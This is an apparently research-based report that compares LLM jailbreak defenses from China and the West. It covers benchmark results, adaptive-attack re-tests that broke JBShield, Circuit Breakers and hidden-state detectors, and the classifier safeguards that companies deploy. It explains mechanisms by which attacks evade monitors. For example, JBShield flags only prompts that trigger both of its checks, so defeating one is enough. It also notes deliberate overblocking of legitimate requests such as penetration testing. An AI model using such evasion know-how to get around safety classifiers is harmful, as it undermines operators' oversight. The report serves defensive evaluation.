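The guard was weak against two attacks, ActorBreaker and MultiJail. ActorBreaker approaches a harmful subject through a series of questions that can each look harmless. The guard's defense success rate against it was 31.79 percent on Mistral and 45.51 percent on Llama. Given the undefended rates in the main results, about half of the attempts on Mistral and over a third of those on Llama would still have succeeded. MultiJail also often got past the guard. A classifier trained mostly on English prompts could easily miss its translated requests, though self-reminder and Llama Guard handled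 them well.

A more serious problem is that these tests don't show how often Hidden State Guard blocks harmless prompts. Xu and colleagues checked the defenses' side effects on logic, mathematics and question answering, and found that most caused little change. Harmless role play would be a harder test, which JBShield failed on two models. The Shanghai team's own plots give some reason for concern, because successful prompts from different attacks form separate clusters in an early layer. A classifier could therefore score well by recognizing each attack's style.

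### What the protection costs

Xu and colleagues measured these additions to the cost of running a model:

| Defense | Tokens | Memory | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 0 | 0 | 0.21 s |
| Self-reminder | 87 | 0 | 1.36 s |
| Llama Guard | 636 | 15,317 MB | 0.82 s |
| Hidden State Guard | 298 | 5,904 MB | 3.23 s |
| Aligner | 2,279 | 5,904 MB | 29.68 s |

Aligner is the least practical defense because it adds half a minute to an answer. It also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks by rewriting correct answers.

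The memory figures may reflect how the team stored the models more than the defenses themselves. A 7B model normally takes about 13,000 MB, so Hidden State Guard and Aligner were probably running in compressed form. Llama Guard's figure matches an uncompressed 8B model, which suggests that the team used a later version than the 2023 7B original they cite.

The paper's text and tables also disagree in places. Xu and colleagues write that self-reminder adds fewer than 50 tokens per round, but their table gives 87. They also write that Hidden State Guard reduces attack success to nearly zero for 9 of 11 attacks, but the table lists 13 attacks and shows near-zero success for 11 of them. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking, but both are reasons to give little weight to small differences in these tables.

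### The Hong Kong comparison

Wang and colleagues tested nine "guardrails", defenses that monitor a chatbot from outside, on Llama-3 8B and Vicuna 13B. Four guardrails came in two versions. For example, one had a version that read only the prompt and another that also read the answer. The researchers used nine attacks, including jailbreaks that users had shared online, automated searches such as GCG, requests in Bengali and two attacks that take several turns. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

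Five of the nine guardrails are American, three come from Hong Kong and one from Singapore. None was developed by a team led from mainland China, so the study is only indirect evidence about Chinese defenses. Its advantage over Security Cube is that it measures false positives, using everyday instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

Where there were two versions, the table shows the one with the better overall score. In the last four columns, 0 is the worst result in the test and 1 is the best. The overall score is the average of five such scores: the other three shown, plus one for attack success and one for the share of attacks that get past the guardrail.

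| Guardrail | Led from | ASR, Llama-3 | ASR, Vicuna | Speed | Memory | False positives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 23.7% | 62.3% | — | — | — | — |
| Prompt Guard | United States | 16.3% | 34.3% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard, reads answers | United States | 22.5% | 50.3% | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| SelfDefend, looks for intention | Hong Kong | 15.0% | 19.9% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
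| WildGuard, reads answers | United States | 15.8% | 22.5% | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Gradient Cuff | Hong Kong | 14.8% | 41.1% | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity filter | United States | 23.9% | 57.0% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| GradSafe | Hong Kong | 22.4% | 63.9% | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| GuardReasoner, reads answers | Singapore | 14.1% | 19.2% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
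| SmoothLLM | United States | 30.3% | 53.7% | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.9 percent for Vicuna without a defense, but their nine individual results average 62.3 percent. By the corrected average, GradSafe did not help Vicuna.

GuardReasoner gave the best protection. Its prompt-only version had the lowest attack success rates, 13.5 percent on Llama-3 and 15.6 percent on Vicuna. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it decides, so it is slow and uses a lot of memory. Most of the other guardrails added at most half a second of delay.

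Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, had the best overall score, mainly because it is fast and uses little memory. It let about 60 percent of the attacks through, but Llama-3 itself refused many of those. Vicuna refused fewer, and attacks on it succeeded more than twice as often with Prompt Guard in place. The overall scores use the Llama-3 results. If they used the Vicuna attack results instead, Prompt Guard and SelfDefend would tie at about 0.80, and Llama Guard would fall to 0.70.

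SelfDefend was arguably the best compromise for a chatbot with weak safety training. Five of the study's six authors had also developed SelfDefend, so a test by another group would be more convincing. SelfDefend's main drawback is false positives. The version that looks for harmful passages, which isn't in the table, blocked 22.1 percent of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. WildGuard may suit an operator who cares more about avoiding over-refusal. It blocked fewer than 5 percent of those prompts when it could read the answer and more than 10 percent when it read only the prompt.

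On Llama-3, SmoothLLM did worse on average than no guardrail because of one attack. ActorAttack, an earlier version of ActorBreaker, succeeded 89 percent of the time with SmoothLLM and 23 percent without it. SmoothLLM made almost no difference on the other eight attacks. Wang and colleagues think it mainly helps against strings like those GCG produces.

X-Teaming, an attack in which several language models cooperate to plan and revise a conversation, succeeded 91 percent of the time on unprotected Llama-3. Gradient Cuff reduced that rate to 64 percent, but it stayed at 85 percent or higher with every other guardrail. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded at least 90 percent of the time with every guardrail. X-Teaming adds about 10 points to most of the average success rates in the table, so the better guardrails stopped nearly all the other attacks on Llama-3.

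### A test of guard models

A third study compares a Chinese guard model with American ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B classified 85.3 percent of prompts correctly, followed by WildGuard at 82.8 percent and IBM's Granite Guardian at 81.0 percent. The Llama Guard models recognized 97 to 99 percent of harmless prompts but only 4.5 to 21.8 percent of harmful ones. The gap between the best Chinese and American guards was therefore much smaller than the gaps among the American guards, as it was in the tests of English answers from BeaverTails.

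### How far the results extend

The protected models in Security Cube and the Hong Kong study have 7 to 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. Larger models follow instructions better, which could change the results for self-reminder in particular. Tests on larger models are feasible. *DoubtProbe* (2026) compares its own defense with self-reminder, goal prioritization, SelfDefend, SmoothLLM and others on Qwen2.5 72B.

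The selection of defenses is also narrow. Xu and colleagues tested five of the 20 defenses in their survey, and neither study includes JBShield, SafeDecoding, Safe Unlearning or a company's own deployed classifiers, such as Anthropic's. Other groups could test some of the missing defenses, since the Security Cube code is public.

Few of the attacks adapted to the defense. In the Hong Kong study, three used fixed prompts and three more used prompts prepared for the chatbot without regard to the guardrail. The remaining three, including X-Teaming, were run separately against each guardrail but followed the same general procedure each time. In Security Cube, attacks could adapt to the protected model's replies, but none was designed to fool the classifier in Hidden State Guard. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that defenses based on hidden states still need tests against attackers who target those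 states.

### Does country of origin predict the results?

Country of origin didn't predict how well these defenses worked. In Security Cube, the two American defenses ranked between the two Chinese ones. In the Hong Kong study, researchers at HKUST led both SelfDefend and GradSafe, but SelfDefend cut attack success on Vicuna by two-thirds while GradSafe didn't reduce it at all.

A better predictor is whether a defense relies on the protected model's own safety training. Self-reminder does, and it failed on Mistral. Gradient Cuff and GradSafe look for signs of refusal or harm in the protected model's gradients, and both did much worse on Vicuna than on Llama-3. Hidden State Guard, SelfDefend, WildGuard and GuardReasoner use a separate model for checking, and they held up better when the protected model was weak. Llama Guard's results show that using a separate model isn't sufficient, though.

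A national difference did appear when Xu and colleagues ran the 13 attacks on ten models without any added defense. The average attack success rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini, 23 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For Chinese models of about the same age, it was 35 percent for Qwen2.5-Max and 62 percent for both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B. The gap remained when the team wrote new requests unlike those in HarmBench, although they didn't test Gemini on these. The LLM-Adaptive attack had never succeeded on Qwen2.5-Max with the HarmBench requests, but it succeeded 74 percent of the time with the new ones.

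These differences are between finished products, so they reflect how much each company invested in safety as well as the methods it used. The team credits the more resistant models' results to training in reasoning about safety, extensive red-teaming and several layers of protection. Not all American models were resistant, since OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 averaged 59 percent, nearly as high as DeepSeek-V3.

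## Do the defenses hold against attackers who know how they work?

Researchers who designed attacks for particular defenses broke most of those defenses, often succeeding more than 90 percent of the time. The broken defenses come from both China and the West. Many other defenses have never been tested this way.

### What a static test leaves out

A static test shows how well a defense stops attacks that already exist. People usually develop those attacks against an undefended model, so a defense may stop them by reacting to a feature that a new attack could omit. An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter, for example, can use readable prompts. Developers may also have designed the defense with the best-known attacks in mind. Nasr and colleagues report that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

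In a credible adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defense works. Security researchers normally assume attackers have this knowledge because a defense that depends on secrecy fails once someone learns the secret. Nasr and colleagues' automated attack on MELON, a defense for AI agents, succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about the defense and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of its paper and implementation.

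The attacker also needs feedback, such as the defended system's replies or a detector's confidence score. Against one defense, the team's attack program first made simple attempts, which all failed. It then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into a working attack. A test that replays stored prompts gives the attacker no chance to refine them in this way.

A large budget matters because a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 2 percent chance of success (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense shouldn't count as truly secure if an attacker with a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. They wanted to find out whether a defense can be broken, not how much it costs to break. A defense that fails this standard could still be useful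 if it makes attacks too expensive for most people.

Finally, a good test includes human attackers. On a selection of tests, the participants in Nasr and colleagues' red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. The competition had hundreds of people and the search was one program, so the result doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap for jailbreaks. People succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against defenses for which automated attacks had reported success rates in the single digits. But the people could use several turns of conversation and the automated attacks used only one, so the extra turns may explain part of the difference.

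Someone also has to check the attacks scored as successful, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring. One of Nasr and colleagues' programs raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which was little evidence of a weakness in the defense. The team therefore checked all its successful attacks by hand.

Even a test that meets all these standards can't prove that a defense is robust. If the attack fails, the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the attack.

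### Twelve defenses under stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. Only two, Robust Prompt Optimization and Circuit Breakers, are mainly jailbreak defenses. The other ten target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's interests.

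A language model trained with reinforcement learning to write attacks got past both jailbreak defenses, succeeding on 98 percent of HarmBench requests against Robust Prompt Optimization and 100 percent against Circuit Breakers. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each request. The attacks used ordinary text, unlike Schwinn's earlier attack on Circuit Breakers, which changed the input embeddings.

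A second attack, which closely followed the published version of GCG, succeeded against Robust Prompt Optimization 96 percent of the time. When Chen and colleagues tested the same defense for their SENTINEL paper, GCG succeeded only 20 percent of the time. The two teams may have used different models, budgets or settings, but the gap shows that a single attack success rate is weak evidence of how well a defense works, even when two tests use an attack with the same name.

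The prompt-injection defenses did little better. Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them and 71 percent against PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters. MetaSecAlign, a trained defense, let through 2 percent of a benchmark's static attacks but 96 percent of the new ones. The human competition covered only prompt injection, so the evidence against the two jailbreak defenses comes entirely from automated attacks.

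None of the 12 defenses appears to come from a group in mainland China. The two jailbreak defenses are Western, as are Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. The study is therefore strong evidence that Western defenses can look much better in their developers' tests than they are. It provides no direct evidence about Chinese defenses, although some use similar methods.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of the trained defenses to training on fixed or weak attacks. They say that in image recognition, adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when it optimized new attacks as the model learned. This explanation fits Circuit Breakers poorly, since its training starts from harmful answers and needs no attacks. Generating new attacks during training also doesn't guarantee robustness in language models. R2D2 does this throughout training, yet *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned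 LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2025) reports a 100 percent attack success rate against it, as judged by GPT-4. R2D2 had learned to resist GCG but was very sensitive to a different kind of prompt.

### How developers tested their own defenses

Developers on both sides have run adaptive tests, but many were small. One of the simplest was of the self-reminder defense. Xie and colleagues wrote two attacks intended to make ChatGPT ignore the reminder, combined them with ten harmful instructions and ran them five times. They found the defense "generally robust", though they show the results only in a chart. The two attacks had the same purpose but different success rates, so the wording mattered. Xie and colleagues did not use the model's replies to improve the attacks, and an attacker who tried hundreds of wordings might have found a much better one.

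The Tsinghua group's test of goal prioritization also relied on handwritten attacks, while PAT's developers used automated ones.

Zhang and colleagues, the Wuhan-led team, also tested JBShield against automated attacks. They adapted GCG, AutoDAN and LLM-Fuzzer to target JBShield's two concepts and generated 50 prompts with each attack for each of five models. The highest success rates were 18 percent for the AutoDAN version on Vicuna 7B and 14 percent for the GCG version on Mistral 7B. Every other rate was 4 percent or lower, and no attack succeeded on Llama-3 8B. The paper's text gives the AutoDAN version's average as 0.4 percent, but the results for the five models average 3.6 percent.

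This was a more serious test than self-reminder's, but zero successes in 50 prompts does not rule out an attack that works occasionally. An attack that worked 5 percent of the time would still fail on all 50 prompts about 8 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁰). More importantly, the test covers only the attacks that the developers thought of. Developers know their defense best, but they also have a reason to stop testing once it appears to work.

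Some groups, including the developers of TERM, RAIN and Safe Unlearning, ran no attacks designed for their own defenses.

The table gives attack success rates where available, with Chinese and joint Chinese work first. A dash means there is no figure or no known test of that kind.

| Defense | Led from | Adaptive test by developers | Attacker's access and budget | Result | Later adaptive re-test |
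|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | Hong Kong, mainland China and Microsoft | Yes | Black-box, two handwritten attacks | "Generally robust" | — |
| Goal prioritization | China | Yes | Black-box, four handwritten attacks | 7.8%, up from 3.6% | — |
| PAT | China | Yes | Automated attacks that could target the prefix | 18–37% for four attacks | — |
| Safe Unlearning | China | No, general attacks only | — | — | — |
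| TERM | China | No | — | — | — |
| JBShield | China | Yes | Three automated attacks, 50 prompts each per model | 0–18% | 41–53% against the detector, 24–31% against the full system |
| MTK | China | Yes | White-box, automated | 13–17% | — |
| Robust Prompt Optimization | West | Attacks were part of the search for the suffix | White-box | — | 96–98% |
| R2D2 | United States | GCG, the attack used in training | White-box | 5.9% | 100% |
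| Circuit Breakers | United States | Attack on input embeddings | White-box | — | 100% in two studies |
| Constitutional Classifiers, prototype | Anthropic | Yes | Black-box, paid human attackers, about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak | — |
| RTV | United States | Yes | White-box, up to 600 steps per prompt | 4–7% | — |

MTK and RTV, two detectors from 2026, are described below. Several studies have also re-tested self-reminder, but with general attacks rather than ones designed to defeat it. A small study by Niloy and Rahaman found the most favorable results, while the JBShield team's were much worse. In the JBShield tests, self-reminder cut average attack success only from 69 to 63 percent on Vicuna 7B, but from 49 to 15 percent on Llama-3 8B.

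The same experiment raises doubts about SafeDecoding, the American method that takes its opening tokens from a safer model. SafeDecoding cut average attack success from 69 to 10 percent on Vicuna 7B, but only from 49 to 45 percent on Llama-3 8B and from 77 to 72 percent on Mistral 7B. These attacks did not target SafeDecoding, so a tailored attack could succeed more often. But the team was comparing SafeDecoding with its own defense and may not have found the best settings for every model.

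### The re-test of JBShield

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports the most detailed outside test of a Chinese jailbreak defense. Derya and Sunar, of Worcester Polytechnic Institute in the United States, attacked JBShield on Llama-3 8B, where all three original adaptive attacks had failed. They had white-box access to the model and the defense, and allowed up to 600 optimization steps per prompt. They used SORRY-Bench's judge, as JBShield's developers had for most of their attacks, so a change of judge is unlikely to explain the different results.

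Their first attempts support part of the original paper. Ordinary GCG did not get past JBShield in their experiments. An attack focused on overcoming the model's refusals succeeded only 1 to 6 percent of the time, because the detector caught nearly all the prompts. Another attack, focused on evading the detector, succeeded at most 50 percent of the time, because many of its prompts got past the detector but didn't produce harmful answers.

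The final attack, which dealt with both problems, succeeded against JBShield's detector 40.6 to 53.4 percent of the time across five configurations, averaging 46.2 percent. JBShield flags a prompt only when it detects both a toxic concept and a jailbreak concept, so an attacker has to defeat only one of the two checks. Every generated prompt scored high enough to trigger the jailbreak check, but almost none triggered the toxic check.

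Derya and Sunar then tested the full system, which also corrects hidden states, and the attack succeeded 23.5 to 30.7 percent of the time. They also recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind and reran the attack each time. Success against the full system ranged from 26.4 to 38.0 percent, so the weakness doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of calibration prompts.

These percentages exclude requests for which the program failed to produce an attack. In the strongest of the original five configurations, it produced attacks for 88 of 100 requests. Counting all 100 requests, the attacks got a harmful answer past the detector for about 47 percent and past the full system for about 27 percent.

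It is less clear how the full system should have behaved. According to the original paper, JBShield corrects hidden states only when it detects a jailbreak. Derya and Sunar describe the two corrections as independent, so the jailbreak correction could act on a prompt that the detector had let through. If JBShield instead made no corrections for such prompts, the success rate against the full system might have been closer to the rate against the detector.

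The re-test also doesn't show exactly why the original adaptive test missed the problem. JBShield's developers had tried to weaken the toxic concept too, but Derya and Sunar say the paper doesn't describe that attack in detail and that they could find no public code for it. Derya and Sunar tested only one model, and their attack requires the model's weights and the details of the defense, which an outsider attacking a commercial chatbot wouldn't have. But JBShield itself requires white-box access, so operators would often use it with open models, whose weights attackers can download.

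As a replacement, Derya and Sunar propose Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely a prompt's hidden states follow the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers, and RTV flags a prompt if they are far from those of both ordinary harmless prompts and plain harmful ones. A plain harmful request can pass because the model should refuse it anyway. Unlike JBShield, RTV needs no jailbreaks for calibration.

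RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield when its threshold was meant to flag 5 percent of ordinary prompts, and 81 percent when the limit was 1 percent. It did worse than JBShield against some older attacks, catching 58 percent of PAIR prompts and 72 percent of AutoDAN prompts, while JBShield's detector had 77 and 97 percent accuracy.

Derya and Sunar also designed two attacks on their own defense, RTV. These succeeded 4 and 7 percent of the time, and the more successful one needed about 13 times as many steps as their attack on JBShield. They argue that an attacker faces a conflict, since changing the hidden states enough to prevent a refusal makes them look less like those of a harmless prompt. This is plausible, but outsiders have yet to test RTV, and Derya and Sunar tested it on only one model, while JBShield's developers tested their own defense on five. Most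 attempts also used nearly all of the 600 steps allowed, so more steps might have led to more successes.

According to Derya and Sunar, Schwinn and a co-author broke both released Circuit Breakers models every time with only three changes to the attack used in the original evaluation.

### Other detectors that read hidden states

JBShield's problem is common among detectors that examine a model's internals. Zhang and colleagues, the group led from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, ran white-box adaptive attacks on four others. HiddenDetect compares a prompt with a refusal direction, SaP checks whether the prompt's hidden state lies inside a region considered safe, HSF applies a small classifier to hidden states, and GradSafe uses gradients.

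The researchers set each detector to flag about 5 percent of harmless prompts. They designed a separate version of GCG for each detector and chose the setting that jailbroke the model most often. The last two columns of the table show the share of attacks that jailbroke the model and escaped detection.

| Detector | Ordinary GCG prompts caught | Adaptive prompts caught, Llama-2 7B | Adaptive prompts caught, Vicuna 7B | Successful evasion, Llama-2 7B | Successful evasion, Vicuna 7B |
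|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% | 17% | 13% |

The four existing detectors caught none of the adaptive attacks on Vicuna. Lowering the thresholds would cause more refusals of harmless prompts, and HSF already flagged 32 percent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

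Hidden State Guard, which had the best average in the Security Cube tests, works much like HSF, so it would probably do much worse against an attacker who could examine its classifier and the separate model that processes the prompts. Anthropic's probe also reads hidden states, but outsiders can't see Claude's hidden states.

The Huazhong group's own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), compares each new prompt with a stored set of harmless and harmful prompts. At each layer of the model, it ranks the stored prompts by their distance from the new one and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. A harmless prompt should stay close to other harmless prompts at every layer, while a jailbreak tends to start near harmful prompts and move toward harmless ones in later layers. MTK flags a prompt when the recorded ranks form an unusual pattern.

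MTK was much more resistant than the other four, but the comparison favors it somewhat. Its ranks don't change smoothly as the prompt changes, so the attack had to optimize an approximation of them. An attacker who searches by trial and error wouldn't need the approximation and might do better. The group followed good practice by reporting the strongest of the several attacks it considered, but no outside team is known to have attacked MTK yet.

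The Huazhong experiments also show that mainland groups run demanding adaptive tests, at least on defenses developed by others. The Huazhong group's overview of existing detectors lists JBShield among those that don't withstand adaptive attacks.

### Does combining defenses help?

An operator can use several defenses together, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether they fail on the same prompts. If two defenses check the same prompt and let through shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that passes both is

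p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each defense lets through 20 percent. If their failures are unrelated, ρ is 0 and only 4 percent of attacks pass both. If ρ is 0.5, the share is 12 percent, so the second defense still helps but much less than one might expect.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Saudi-based researchers Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven defenses on Vicuna 7B against attackers who knew which defense they faced. The defenses were an 8B guard model, two hidden-state probes, a safety prompt, a SmoothLLM-style method and two filters for odd-looking text. With no defense, an automated search for readable prompts succeeded 74 percent of the time. The guard model cut this to 3 percent and the SmoothLLM-style method to 65 percent. The other five made no clear difference.

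The guard model's result did not hold for a different attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts. Although this attacker had only a thirtieth of the search budget, 19 percent of its prompts got past the guard. One of the probes separated harmful from harmless prompts well in an ordinary test but blocked none of the adaptive attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared which requests got past each defense when the attacker targeted it separately. No two defenses had failures that overlapped clearly more than those from two runs of the same attack on the undefended model. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever the defense. This makes it hard to tell whether two defenses share a weakness, but the results don't support assuming that their failures are unrelated.

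Wherever the data allowed a clear comparison, more attacks passed the complete set of defenses than the researchers had estimated from testing each defense individually. False refusals also accumulate when defenses are combined, and the complete set wrongly refused 83 percent of harmless test prompts, compared with an estimate of 60 percent.

Systems modeled on those that companies deploy are also vulnerable. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built an open set of classifiers that stopped every standard attack on a set of highly dangerous requests, but an attack designed for those classifiers succeeded 71 percent of the time.

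### Countries, or universities and companies?

The results don't show that Chinese defenses are weaker than Western ones against adaptive attacks. Attackers succeeded more often against Robust Prompt Optimization, R2D2 and Circuit Breakers than against JBShield, but the tests differed, so this doesn't show that JBShield is stronger. Derya and Sunar allowed 600 steps of one kind of attack, while Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to attack each defense. The teams also used different judges and models.

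Poor testing is common on both sides. Nasr and colleagues criticize evaluations that reuse known attacks, and their examples include the self-reminder paper and reports from Meta and xAI, so rich companies don't necessarily test their defenses well. Google's Model Armor was one of the filters that failed more than 90 percent of the time.

Money does make some tests possible. *The Attacker Moves Second* has 14 authors, of whom nine worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and only two at universities, according to the paper's listing at the USENIX Security conference. One of their attack programs started from a private language model without safety training, which few universities could obtain. Their competition offered $20,000 in prizes. Anthropic could pay people to attack its prototype for months, though McKenzie and colleagues warn that even this kind of test may greatly overestimate security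 if time is limited.

Academic groups can run useful adaptive tests of defenses for small open models without a company's budget. Two researchers at one American university broke JBShield, and the Huazhong group broke four detectors on 7B models. The JailTrickBench evaluation showed that at least some Chinese university groups have the resources for larger tests than most defense papers report.

A bigger difference may be whether anyone other than the developers has tried to break a defense. Robust Prompt Optimization, R2D2 and Circuit Breakers all failed after outsiders designed new attacks, and so did JBShield. None of the other Chinese and joint Chinese defenses in the table is known to have had an outside adaptive test. They may have attracted less attention from attackers or be too new, as MTK is, so the lack of a published break is weak evidence that they would hold.

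## Which of these defenses are in use?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run classifier safeguards in their main products. Chinese companies also filter their chatbots, partly because regulations require it, but there is little public evidence that any of them relies on a jailbreak defense from a university. Researchers use the university defenses mainly as baselines for new methods, and anyone can download the published code and models.

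### Claude

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its classifiers covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. This coverage was much broader than before. Anthropic's earlier biology classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cybersecurity requests.

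When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead and the user receives a notice. Users with harmless requests still get an answer, so false alarms are easier to tolerate than if the request were refused. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved this fallback. That figure can't be compared with the 0.05 percent refusal rate for the 2026 redesign of Constitutional Classifiers, because the redesign covered fewer subjects and its rate is a share of traffic rather than of sessions. Cunningham and colleagues also measured that rate in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers labeled real traffic without blocking it.

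Before the launch, participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours attacking the cybersecurity safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though the AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. An outside partner also tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and none worked. The second result is weaker evidence because the test was static.

Researchers at Amazon soon got around the safeguards with prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and, on June 12, placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

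According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company still trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

Anthropic also explained why it blocks many requests that it believes are harmless. Blocking anything that isn't clearly safe creates a "safety margin" around the dangerous material, so an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only low-risk answers.

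Anthropic intends to block some legitimate requests. It divides cybersecurity requests into four groups and aims to block two of them completely. These are plainly harmful work, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing (attacking a client's system to find its weaknesses). A professional tester could therefore be refused help by Fable 5 even if the classifiers worked perfectly, and the refusal wouldn't count as a false positive when measured against Anthropic's policy.

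Anthropic has since relaxed the safeguards. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the biology classifier's constitution and retraining the classifier cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, so the figure does not measure only an improvement in the classifiers' accuracy.

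### GPT and Gemini

OpenAI has run its two-tier biology monitor since at least July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes similar layers for cybersecurity: refusal training, classifiers that check how the model is used, and later analysis to find abusive accounts. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, so a researcher testing from an ordinary account would not see the stricter behavior.

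OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes another monitor, which covers all of Astra's work with outside tools. It is meant to stop the model from taking unauthorized actions. Such actions can happen without a jailbreak, so this monitor shouldn't count as a jailbreak defense, even though it also uses classifiers.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the company released the model with precautionary protections for cybersecurity and CBRN subjects. It adds that Google's guardrails "may include" query filters, safety fine-tuning and input filtering, so it is unclear exactly what ran on Gemini 3 Pro.

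In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that Google deployed hidden-state probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. In their own experiments, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, they checked only the user's input.

The main difficulty was length. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost over ten times as much. The probe the researchers selected gives each token a score v and a weight α, then averages the scores within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average:

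probe score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), summing over the ten tokens that end at t

In an invented example, a prompt has 10,000 equally weighted tokens. Ten neighboring tokens score 5 and the rest score −1. The average over the whole prompt is about −0.99, which looks harmless, but the highest window average is 5.

The researchers also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe allows prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high ones, and Flash classifies the rest. This combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, the first stage passes all suspicious material to the second for a decision.

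Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google's use of probes shows that they are efficient and accurate enough for a large service, but it is weak evidence that they stop a determined attacker.

Google at first withheld its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards that act while the model is in use, action against abusive accounts, and tests of resistance to jailbreaks involving cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm.

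The table summarizes the clearest cases.

| Product | Subjects covered | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology | A reasoning model checks it and can block it |
| Gemini, by January 2026 | Cyber misuse | Not specified |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | A weaker Claude model answers |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cybersecurity and biology | OpenAI's system can pause or stop the work |

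### Did the companies borrow from universities?

Google's probes build on published research. Kramár and colleagues credit earlier papers for each basic design they tested and cite the Circuit Breakers paper as an example of one kind of probe. The citation doesn't mean that Gemini uses the Circuit Breakers training method, which changes a model's weights.

JBShield and Hidden State Guard detect jailbreaks from hidden states, as Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's classifiers do. Researchers were training linear probes on neural networks by 2016, so the resemblance doesn't show that the companies copied the Chinese methods. Anthropic and OpenAI don't name any university's jailbreak defense in their launch posts for Fable 5 and Astra.

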